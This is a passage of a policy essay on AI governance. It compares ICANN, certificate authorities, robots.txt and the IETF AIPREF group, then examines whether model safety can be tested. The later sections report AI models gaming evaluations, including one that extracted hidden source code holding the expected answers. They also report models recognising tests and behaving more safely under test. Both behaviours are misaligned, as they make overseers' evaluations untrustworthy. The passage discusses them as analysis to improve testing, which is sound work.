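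ICANN rarely has to use its strongest penalties. Monthly figures from ICANN (2026) show that it resolved about 21 abuse cases a month between June 2025 and May 2026, usually after the registrar had suspended the domain. It sent breach notices over DNS abuse in only one of those months and sent no suspension or termination notices. The threat of termination may have persuaded registrars to cooperate, but many might have suspended the domains anyway once ICANN pointed them out.

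Most of ICANN's registrar terminations have little to do with abuse. In April 2026 ICANN terminated 11 registrars, mainly over unpaid fees (Hedlund, 2026, *Contractual Compliance Report*). In May it ended its agreements with four more, none of which managed any domains.

In the year to June 2026, ICANN also closed 97 per cent of the abuse complaints it received as invalid (ICANN, 2026), though an invalid complaint isn't necessarily false. In all but 71 of the 5,034 phishing complaints it rejected in May, the registrar had already suspended the domain or the complainant hadn't shown that they had reported it to the registrar first.

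ICANN checks whether a registrar investigated a suspected phishing site and responded properly, but it doesn't decide whether the site really is phishing. In effect, it enforces a process requirement. An AI body could similarly check whether a developer had carried out the required tests and acted on the results, without settling every argument about whether the model was safe.

These figures don't measure whether there is less abuse overall. ICANN's own board warned that compliance data can't do this, because ICANN sees only the cases that reach it. Interisle, a consultancy that studies cybercrime, found one registrar where 88 per cent of registrations were malicious. It blames this partly on fierce price competition, since criminals are repeat customers who buy millions of domain names a year.

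ICANN has since proposed to look for offenders itself, under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026). A working group is also considering whether registrars that find an abusive domain should have to check the customer's other domains. The group aims to publish its initial report by February 2027, almost three years after the original rules took effect.

### What ICANN will not police

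ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating content, so it turns away complaints about the content of websites. Its definition of abuse also excludes copyright infringement. Content is hard to separate neatly from misuse of a domain, since a phishing page is also content, but ICANN treats phishing as misuse. It could therefore act against a registrar that ignored an AI-run phishing site, but not over a chatbot's answers to its users.

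Even if ICANN changed its bylaws, taking away a developer's domain name would be a fairly weak penalty. The developer could move its website to a country-code domain and give its customers the new address. Its models would run as before, and it could keep training new ones.

ICANN has also refused to use the root zone to punish a country. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru and .su, which was originally the Soviet Union's. This would have blocked about five million sites, according to McCarthy (2022), in *Revitalising Global Internet Governance*. Göran Marby, then ICANN's chief executive, replied that punishing countries was not part of its mission. RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, also declined similar requests.

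McCarthy says both organisations put the unity of the internet first. They had a practical reason to do so, because governments let ICANN run the root partly on the understanding that it won't take sides. If it had disconnected Russia, other governments would have made similar requests, and some might have set up rival roots. This suggests ICANN would be very reluctant to punish an AI developer, especially one whose home government objected.

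### How browser makers punish certificate companies

Enforcement has been harsher in the system behind HTTPS. A certificate links a website's domain name to the key that encrypts its traffic, so that a visitor's browser can tell the real site from an impostor. Companies and non-profits called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers accept certificates only from authorities on a trusted list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the most important lists.

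Different organisations write the rules, look for breaches and punish offenders:

- The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the Baseline Requirements. These cover such matters as how to check who controls a domain and how quickly to cancel a faulty certificate. A proposal needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the authorities that vote and a majority of the browser makers that do.
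- Auditors check each authority every year. The authority chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient.
- Outsiders also look for mistakes. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs, which anyone can search.
- Browser makers decide whether to keep an authority on their lists. If they remove it, visitors to its customers' websites see a security warning, and the customers have to buy certificates elsewhere.

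Symantec was one of the biggest authorities when it lost this trust. In 2015 Google discovered through the public logs that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec blamed improper testing and dismissed some employees. In 2017, after an independent researcher found more problems, Google's engineers said Symantec had failed to validate at least 30,000 certificates properly. Symantec said the real number was 127.

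Google nevertheless announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in the company. Chrome stopped trusting the last of the certificates in October 2018. Mozilla postponed the same step that month because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites still used them. Even an organization with the power to cut off a rule-breaker may hesitate when doing so would also harm its own users.

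Entrust, another long-established authority, lost browsers' trust in 2024. That March it discovered that more than 20,000 of its certificates lacked a required piece of information. The error posed little direct danger, but Entrust kept issuing the faulty certificates for a time and failed to cancel them by the deadline. It said that cancelling them quickly would disrupt its customers. In June, Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, and said Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates later that year. Mozilla and Apple took similar steps. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a rival, in early 2025.

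The CA/Browser Forum had no power to expel either company from the market. Browser makers, however, could impose a rule that the forum had rejected. In 2019, Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from about 27 months to 13. Every browser maker that voted was in favour, but the certificate authorities voted it down. A few months later, Apple announced that its products would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 13 months. The authorities had to comply, because few websites were willing to lose visitors with iPhones.

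The best example of a multi-stakeholder body with an enforceable security standard depends on a handful of companies that can overrule it. This isn't necessarily bad, since the forum gives the authorities a say in the rules and most changes go through it. But an AI standards body that copied only the forum would have no way to punish anyone.

### Does a gatekeeper need a unique resource?

Some people doubt that AI could have an equivalent of ICANN at all. Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford University and a longtime participant in internet governance, makes this argument in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*

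A domain name is useful only if it leads everyone to the same place, so everyone has a reason to use a single list of names. Whoever manages the list can set conditions for getting on it and charge fees, which pay for ICANN and its open meetings. Mok says nobody wants "one world, one AI" the way people once wanted one internet. Users want a choice of models, and many governments want their own. He concludes that ICANN can't be a template for AI governance, although he would like AI governance to share power more widely, as multi-stakeholder bodies try to do.

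Mok is right that AI has no equivalent of the root zone. Two developers can train similar models without interfering with each other, and neither needs an entry on a common list.

But certificates show that a gatekeeper can have power without controlling something unique, as long as it is hard to do without. There are dozens of certificate authorities and several lists of trusted ones. Browser makers have power because a few of them supply almost everyone, and most people never change the list that comes with their browser.

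A big enough party can respond to exclusion by building a substitute. When sanctions in 2022 prevented some Russian websites from renewing their certificates, Russia set up its own certificate authority. The major Western browsers didn't accept its certificates, but Yandex's browser did, and officials advised people to switch to it. Russia could do this because it had its own browser and a large domestic audience. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, would be even better placed to build substitutes.

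### Possible gatekeepers for AI

For cutting off a developer to work as a penalty, the developer must be unable to go round the gatekeeper, someone must detect the breach, and the gatekeeper must be willing to act. The earlier safety game needed only a 25 per cent chance of detection, but it assumed that the offender would lose all the benefits of being connected. These are rough judgements of five candidates:

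| Gatekeeper | Can developers go round it? | Can it see a breach? | Does it have a reason to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Hard for new chips, but old ones keep working | Hardly at all | Little, unless a government orders it |
| Cloud providers | Easy for developers with enough of their own data centres, hard for others | Partly | Mixed, since some own shares in developers |
| Hosts of model weights | Easy once copies exist | Yes, by testing the model | Some, to protect their reputation |
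| App stores | Fairly easy, through the web | Only in part | Some, to protect their customers |
| Issuers of agent identities | Easy where websites accept unidentified visitors | Only if others report it | Some against operators, little against developers |

**Chip making** is concentrated in the fewest companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced models, and relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. TSMC depends on ASML, the Dutch firm that alone supplies the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Google designs its own AI chips but also relies on TSMC. A leading developer that couldn't buy new chips would gradually fall behind.

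Withholding chips wouldn't affect a model the developer had already trained, because its existing chips would keep working. Nvidia could refuse repairs and software updates, but that would take effect slowly. Some American politicians have proposed building controls into chips, but in 2025 Nvidia rejected "kill switches", arguing that hackers could exploit them.

Chip makers also can't see whether a customer skipped a safety test, although an outside evaluator could tell them. The bigger problem is that chip makers have little reason to punish a customer that spends billions of dollars with them. The US government has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, which shows that a state can limit developers' access to chips, at least partly. Chinese firms have responded by smuggling chips and developing their own.

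**Cloud providers** can act faster because they can switch off computers that a developer is already using. They know when a customer is using thousands of chips for weeks, which suggests the customer is training a large model. They generally don't know how the model performs in safety tests, and customers expect them to keep out of confidential work. A provider could require test results as a condition of service, as ICANN requires registrars to accept conditions before they can sell domain names.

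Cloud providers have cut off customers before, though not for breaking AI safety standards. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and Parler was back online with another host about a month later. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved the data out. An AI developer would find it much harder to switch providers, because few companies could supply tens of thousands of advanced chips at short notice.

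But the providers have conflicts of interest. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. Cutting off one of these developers would damage the provider's investment. It might also break a contract, unless the developer had agreed in advance to follow the standard.

A cloud provider cannot stop a developer that can train and run its models in its own data centres. Google, Meta and xAI all have large ones. Google is an extreme case because it also designs AI chips, rents out computing power, runs an app store and makes the most popular browser. If it broke an AI safety rule, it would own most of the gatekeepers that might punish it. It could still lose access to Apple's devices or TSMC's factories, but Apple and TSMC both do a great deal of business with it.

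**Hosts of model weights**, such as Hugging Face, can examine a suspect model directly because they have a copy, and they can take it down. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an offensive message board. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies kept circulating elsewhere. Removal may stop casual users from finding a model, but it won't stop someone determined to misuse it.

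Open-weight models also limit what the other gatekeepers can achieve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If a cloud provider shut down a closed model with a dangerous ability, an open-weight model might have the same ability a few months later. Four months could be long enough to prepare some defences, and the lag may be longer for particular abilities. Being cut off would still cost the closed model's developer revenue, so the threat could deter carelessness even if a shutdown couldn't keep the ability out of circulation for long.

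**App stores** can remove a chatbot's app, and Apple and Google already review the apps they distribute. They can test how an app responds, but they can't check what the developer did before releasing the model. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app disappeared from both companies' Italian stores while Italy's privacy regulator was questioning DeepSeek about its use of personal data. Its model weights remained free to download. A developer can also offer its chatbot through a website and sell to businesses that connect their own software to the model. Removal from an app store could therefore hurt a company that sells mainly to consumers, but would have much less effect on one that sells mainly to businesses.

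**Issuers of agent identities** would be the closest equivalent to certificate authorities if websites came to require credentials from AI agents. An issuer could revoke the credentials of an agent that committed fraud, and the naming proposals made to internet bodies might provide some of the infrastructure. But the credentials would mostly identify operators, so issuers could punish a developer only by refusing credentials to every agent that used its models, including agents whose operators had done nothing wrong. An operator might also evade the ban by having its agent use an ordinary browser and pass as a person.

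A standards body could try to combine several gatekeepers, as the web does. The body would write the rules, evaluators would report breaches, and chip makers and cloud providers would refuse to supply offenders. Competition law might prevent this, because rivals that agree to boycott a customer can face legal action. Browser makers reduce this risk by deciding separately, but if cloud providers did the same, any that kept serving an offender would gain the business the others refused.

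Browser makers also have better reasons to act than chip makers or cloud providers do. A bad certificate endangers their own users, and they lose little by removing a certificate authority because websites can buy certificates from another one. A chip maker or cloud provider that dropped a leading AI developer would give up huge revenue, mostly to protect people who aren't its customers. Developers are reluctant to follow costly safety rules for the same reason. Gatekeepers will probably act against small or disreputable developers, as ICANN did against Trustname, but they are unlikely to cut off a leading one unless a government requires it or their own customers are in danger.

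## What happened when internet standards asked AI companies to hold back

AI developers train their models partly on pages gathered by crawlers, programs that automatically visit websites and copy what they find. An IETF standard lets a site's owner ask crawlers to stay away. A company that complies loses data it wants, while most of the benefit goes to the site's owner. No other internet standard so closely resembles a safety rule that developers might resist.

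Publishers now have more reason to ask AI companies to hold back. Pew Research Center recorded the searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a way for websites to charge AI agents, reports that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

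### A request in two lines

Martijn Koster, who ran a website, came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed it, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. It is a text file at a fixed address on a site, and crawlers are supposed to read it before they fetch anything else. These two lines ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to leave the whole site alone:

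```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler. The slash in the second covers every page, because every page's path on the site begins with one.

Search engines followed the robots.txt convention for more than 20 years before the IETF made it a standard in 2022. The standard, *RFC 9309*, says crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules in a site's robots.txt file, which "are not a form of access authorization". If a crawler ignores the file, the site's server will send it the page anyway.

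Search engines had good reason to respect sites' rules on crawling, since they sent visitors to those sites and needed access to them. AI developers offer sites less in return, and many sites have restricted their crawlers. In April 2023 almost no sites restricted AI crawlers. *terms.txt* reports that a year later, restrictions covered more than 5 per cent of the text in several large training collections, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

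### Whether AI crawlers obey

One of the largest studies of compliance, the peer-reviewed *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), examines 130 crawlers that identified themselves in 40 days of a university's web logs. The researchers changed the robots.txt files in stages, starting with a request to slow down and ending with a request to stay away altogether.

For the strictest version, they divided the number of times a crawler fetched robots.txt by its total number of requests. An obedient crawler would fetch nothing else, so it would score 1. A crawler that fetched robots.txt ten times and other pages 30 times would score 0.25. (The score has a flaw, because a crawler can raise it by rereading robots.txt more often, without fetching any fewer forbidden pages.)

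Crawlers complied less as the requests became stricter. Those that gather data for search-engine marketing complied most, closely followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, which surprised the researchers. Individual crawlers differed widely, and some disobeyed the requests even though their companies had publicly promised to obey them.

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), researchers built one website that barred all crawlers and another that barred AI crawlers by name, and recorded visits from September 2024 to March 2025. They also prompted AI assistants to visit, including 23 that fetched pages through outside developers' software. Most of the big companies' crawlers obeyed, but most of those 23 assistants did not. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports similar findings from earlier research and adds that some apparent violations came from impostors using a known crawler's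 name.

These studies mostly identify crawlers by the names the crawlers give, so they could miss a company that disguises its crawler. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of making its crawler look like an ordinary Chrome browser when sites blocked it. Perplexity disputed this. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it stood to gain from the accusation.

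The newest figures, which look much worse, measure how often crawlers request robots.txt, not whether they obey it. ScalePost, which measures publishers' visibility in AI products, tracked more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days in autumn 2026. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests, and only 0.15 per cent were for robots.txt, according to Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* Digiday concluded that crawlers "rarely even check" the file.

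That doesn't follow, because a crawler can read robots.txt once and then fetch thousands of pages, and RFC 9309 lets it reuse its copy for a day. ScalePost's figure works out to 1.5 million checks, or up to 1,000 a day for each property, which is not obviously too few. ScalePost also has a commercial interest, since publishers worried about AI crawlers are its likely customers.

The largest AI developers seem to obey robots.txt most of the time when they crawl under their own names. This is some evidence that voluntary standards can work, but robots.txt has restrained smaller operators much less.

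### Two years of argument over definitions

robots.txt was a poor fit for AI from the start. An owner could say which crawlers might visit, but not what their operators might do with the pages. To opt out of AI training, she had to list each company's crawler separately and keep the list up to date.

In January 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, to fix this by defining a vocabulary for preferences about AI and a way to attach them to web pages. The group's charter, in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication and audits of AI training. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the group's main draft, accordingly says that a company receiving a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it.

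The group struggled to agree even on a voluntary standard. Its first deadline was August 2025, and in June it expected to meet it or "only slip slightly", according to the IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025). But over the summer, participants disagreed about whether to include a category for AI's use of content outside training. Open Future (2026), the campaign group where Paul Keller works, called the two positions "irreconcilable".

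In September 2025 the chairs issued a last call for objections and received more than they expected. Several participants challenged the whole approach, arguing that AI is "a technique, not a purpose", as the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) puts it. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, so a publisher who refused all use of AI might disappear from search results. The IETF moved the deadline back a year.

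The editors then tried defining preferences by what a company produces, such as a trained model, an AI-generated answer or a list of search results. In November, participants argued over a catch-all category for automated processing. Publishers wanted it to cover uses nobody had thought of yet. Others objected that it would also cover screen readers and captioning tools for disabled people. The chairs found no consensus and expected to drop the category, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated record that the group supplies for convenience.

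By March 2026 the chairs wanted only a "Minimum Viable Product", according to minutes published by the IETF (2026). The group spent three days in April on the meaning of "training" and "search". Participants asked whether training a spam filter should count as AI training, and whether a search engine could translate the excerpts it displayed. They also discussed AI systems that look up web pages to answer a question, which some said were replacing search traffic and reducing visits to small publishers' sites, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026).

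The August 2026 draft has just two categories: training a model that generates content, and search that links back to the original page. Systems that look up pages to write answers have no category of their own. The draft and a version that the IETF posted in September both carry a warning in capital letters that the contents do not reflect the group's consensus. The group had missed its second deadline.

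The group included people from browser makers, search engines, publishers and AI companies, so a shortage of expertise doesn't explain the delay. Its members disagreed about who should benefit from published work, and some argued in November that balancing these interests was a job for legislators. An AI safety standard would raise the same kind of dispute whenever its drafters had to weigh a model's usefulness against its risks.

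### The companies choose their own signal

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a much simpler proposal to AIPREF. A site's owner would write an ordinary robots.txt rule, but address it to `__usage_ai-training` instead of naming a crawler. Every participating company would treat the rule as a refusal of AI training. The proposal would use the definition of training that AIPREF had been working on.

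Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said the same day that they would honour the signal, although Kelley's draft is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. Anthropic had begun work on supporting it. OpenAI promised support "in the coming months", Microsoft plans to add it in February 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year. Meta welcomed the idea, but its spokesman did not make clear whether it would obey the signal, according to Infobae's *Los sitios web podrán prohibir en un solo paso* (2026).

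Alex Springer, of the publisher coalition SPUR, told Digiday that the companies were using their collective weight to force through an unreviewed draft. His complaint about procedure is fair, but the companies also gave publishers something that AIPREF had not delivered in almost 22 months.

They made only a limited concession. Saying nothing does not count as a preference, and neither does barring all crawlers with the usual wildcard, an asterisk in place of a crawler's name. Springer argued that this treats content as available for training unless its owner objects. A line refusing training will also have different effects at different companies. Google plans to treat it as also refusing "grounding" (supplying web pages to the model when it answers a question) in its Gemini app. Microsoft will let owners decide about grounding separately.

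The companies may also give up little by honoring the signal. Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* points out that it can't undo past crawling. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with publishers, called the signal "window dressing" and said none of the companies had promised to stop buying data from others who ignore it, or to stop using free archives such as Common Crawl. If a developer can get the same articles elsewhere, its promise is weak evidence that it would accept a safety rule that slowed it down.

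### From a request to a block

An owner who wants more than a promise can refuse to serve the crawler. To do this she has to recognise it, and any crawler can claim to be another one. Flanagan notes that a separate IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on this problem. Its method uses digital signatures:

1. A crawler's operator creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one on its own website.
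2. The crawler uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers details such as the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor can copy the crawler's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.
4. The site decides whether to send the page.

A valid signature proves who sent a crawler, but an operator that wants to hide can leave its requests unsigned. So the method protects a site only if the site also blocks unsigned crawlers, which it has to do without blocking human visitors.

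Most owners leave that work to a content network such as Cloudflare, which receives requests for a website and passes on the ones it accepts. If the owner chooses to block AI crawlers, Cloudflare looks for their names, network addresses and behaviour, and refuses to send them the page. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It serves roughly a fifth of all websites, so a crawler it blocks loses access to a lot of material. It also runs a service that lets sites charge crawlers for access, which gives it a reason to make blocking common.

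Even Cloudflare relies on requests when a company uses one crawler for several purposes. If it blocked Google's main crawler to prevent AI training, a site would also disappear from Google's search results. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's setting against AI training has instead added an objection to the site's robots.txt file and let Google, Apple and Microsoft continue to index pages for search, according to MediaNews' *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI* (2026). Site owners would lose the most by blocking these companies, so they have to trust them to honor the objection.

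### Where the law gives the signal force

American law has so far done little to make robots.txt enforceable. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, alleging that GPTBot's activity rose on some of its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. One claim relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted work.

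Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. He said robots.txt controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025). A crawler can ignore the file without getting past any barrier. Stein also refused to let Ziff Davis add new allegations about industry practice, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis motion to amend* (2025) reports.

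The rulings cover only one statute, and other claims in the case survived. A company that ignores robots.txt may still infringe copyright by copying what it finds. Stein's reasoning also suggests that a site owner who used a real barrier, such as a password, would have a stronger case than one who only asked crawlers to stay out.

In the EU, a machine-readable objection can change a copyright owner's legal rights. A 2019 directive lets companies copy material for data mining if they have lawful access to it, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected a claim by the publisher DPG Media against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service, partly because DPG's robots.txt files had barred only certain named AI crawlers. A signal that applies to every company would avoid this problem.

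The EU also has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter, signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. The measure also covers later versions of the protocol if the IETF shows that they are technically feasible and that AI companies and publishers can implement them. Signing is voluntary, but the Internet Society's *AI Preferences (aipref)* says the EU is putting "a lot of pressure" on AI companies to sign.

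The four companies that promised to honour the new signal had all signed the code, while Meta had refused. With so few companies, this could be a coincidence. But Google said it was responding partly to regulators and described the signal as consistent with the code, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. European law probably explains some of the companies' willingness, though lawsuits and bad publicity also put pressure on them.

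The prospect of legal force may also have made agreement harder. At AIPREF's November 2025 meetings, one participant wanted the group to keep its categories narrow because, he argued, the European Commission would probably treat an IETF extension of robots.txt as binding through the code. Keller disputed that EU law made any of the group's work mandatory. People who lose an argument over an ordinary IETF standard can decline to use it. They might not have that choice if a regulator later enforced the standard, so they have more reason to keep objecting.

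### What outsiders can see and refuse

robots.txt is easier to police than most safety rules would be, because a crawler has to request every page it takes. The owner's server records the request and can refuse it. She needs no help from the developer to discover a breach by a crawler she recognises, or to stop it.

The new training signal lacks much of this advantage because it governs what a company does with a page after fetching it. If Google fetches an article for its search engine and then trains Gemini on it, the publisher's logs won't show the training. The publisher would have to trust Google, or sue and try to obtain its records.

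A website can also turn away an AI agent that misbehaves, but a model's dangerous behaviour usually doesn't pass through a potential victim's server. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen, the people at risk can't see or interrupt the conversation. Outside researchers can test released models with such questions, but not models that developers use only internally. Potential victims also have little to bargain with, unlike publishers, who can withhold articles that developers want.

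## Whether model behaviour can be written as a testable standard

Anyone enforcing a behavioural requirement must be able to show when a model breaks it. Engineers use conformance tests to check whether products meet interoperability standards. Researchers can test models too, but it is much harder to tell from the results whether a model complies.

### Two conformance tests

MCP messages follow the JSON-RPC format. A request must include the format's version number and the name of an operation. Any competent programmer can write a checker from the specification, and checkers written independently should accept and reject the same messages.

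Carleton (2026), a maintainer of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), reports that the version released in July 2026 was the first to make conformance tests of this kind part of approving a change. Under the protocol's rules, whoever sponsors a change to its observable behaviour must match each "must" in the text to a test, or record why there isn't one. Earlier tests had sometimes revealed that two software libraries behaved differently although both were described as compliant.

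Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, official libraries in the top tier must pass every applicable test. A library that fails one for four weeks can lose its place in that tier, which is a mild penalty.

If a standard required that a model never help anyone build a weapon, a tester couldn't try every request. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10<sup>60</sup> possible strings of 20 words, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, nobody can list the ones that aren't. The answers would also be hard to judge, because an account of how nerve agents affect the body could help either a doctor or a poisoner. A model may also refuse a request once and grant it the next time, or grant it after its developer updates the model or connects it to a search engine.

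Protocol tests, like tests of model behaviour, can't cover every case, and software that passes them may still contain bugs. But the protocol's specification usually settles what the software should have done, so there is little disagreement about a bug once someone finds it. People could disagree much more about whether a model's answer would "help build a weapon".

### What a clean record proves

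A standards body could set a maximum failure rate instead of demanding perfection. Take a limit of one usable answer in every 10,000 attempts to extract instructions for making a nerve agent. Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts and gets nothing usable from any of them. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The tester can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

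(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

Computers can run 30,000 trials, though checking the answers may be expensive. The bigger problem is that the verdict depends partly on luck. A model that fails once in 30,000 trials on average, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. Two laboratories testing it separately would reach opposite verdicts nearly half the time. Running more trials and allowing a few failures would reduce the disagreement, but it would cost more.

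A regulator may also want more than 95 per cent confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. This regulator needs enough clean trials to bring the odds that the model is unsafe down to 1 in 100, which takes at least 915 trials for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. According to the paper, existing practice can comfortably reach the first figure but not the last.

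Even a model that meets the limit will fail many times if enough people use it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries. A million attempts at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 sets of usable instructions.

That study collected 9,000 answers from each model, but they came from only 90 prompts. If a model had answered safely every time, the 3/*n* bound on its rate of unsafe answers would be 1 in 3,000, assuming all the answers were independent. For the share of new prompts that would cause trouble, however, the sample is 90 and the bound is only 1 in 30.

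The other difficulty is deciding what to count. About 6 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS were gibberish. Google's Gemma produced almost no gibberish, but about 14 per cent of its answers were classed as failures to refuse. Which model looks worse depends partly on which of these a standard treats as a failure.

### People who look for failures

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will face. Someone who wants a recipe for a nerve agent doesn't choose prompts at random. If one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a person who uses a computer to try 50,000 has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding one that works. They may then be able to reuse it and post it online for others. The failure rate would depend on how many people copied them, which the tester could not have learned from random prompts.

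*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting failures at the scale of real use from far fewer test queries. This could help testers, who can't run as many queries as a model will receive in use. But a forecast based on ordinary queries would still be unreliable if attackers later phrased their requests in ways the testers hadn't tried.

Developers sometimes account for persistence by giving a model several tries at each task, which makes their results harder to compare. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results published by developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 tries at each. A report on Google's Gemini also counted tasks, with 5 to 30 tries at each depending on its complexity. These counts can't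 go directly into the 3/*n* formula because they aren't numbers of independent trials. A result of "0 per cent" without a number of trials is even less informative because it may be rounded.

### Models that recognise a test

A clean record also proves less if the model behaves better under test than in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A transcript's score rose with the number of answers that pointed to a test.

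The researchers used these scores to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, which a model could do without changing its behaviour. Anthropic found some evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 does change its behaviour. When the company suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, according to a passage from Anthropic's report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic said its tests might therefore understate the risk of misuse. But it also suggested that wondering whether it is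 being tested might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would also wonder this in real use. Mowshowitz thought this should be fairly easy to check.

Testers can't rely on a model's output to show whether it suspects a test. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model shows significant awareness of being evaluated and doesn't always mention it. The problem extends beyond the leading companies' models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

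A standard could require developers to make their tests realistic and to report how easily models recognised them. Li and colleagues have published their software for measuring this. The requirement would be useful, but a model that failed to recognise most of the tests might still recognise the most important one.

### One model, several scores

Two attempts in 2026 show that even a model's capabilities can be difficult to measure. Capabilities ought to be easier to measure than good behaviour, because a model either completes a task or doesn't.

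In June, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

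| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement, and another expert could reach a different one from the same evidence.

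The second case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which a player has to work out the rules without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, each with a different harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent with one that also preserved its earlier reasoning.

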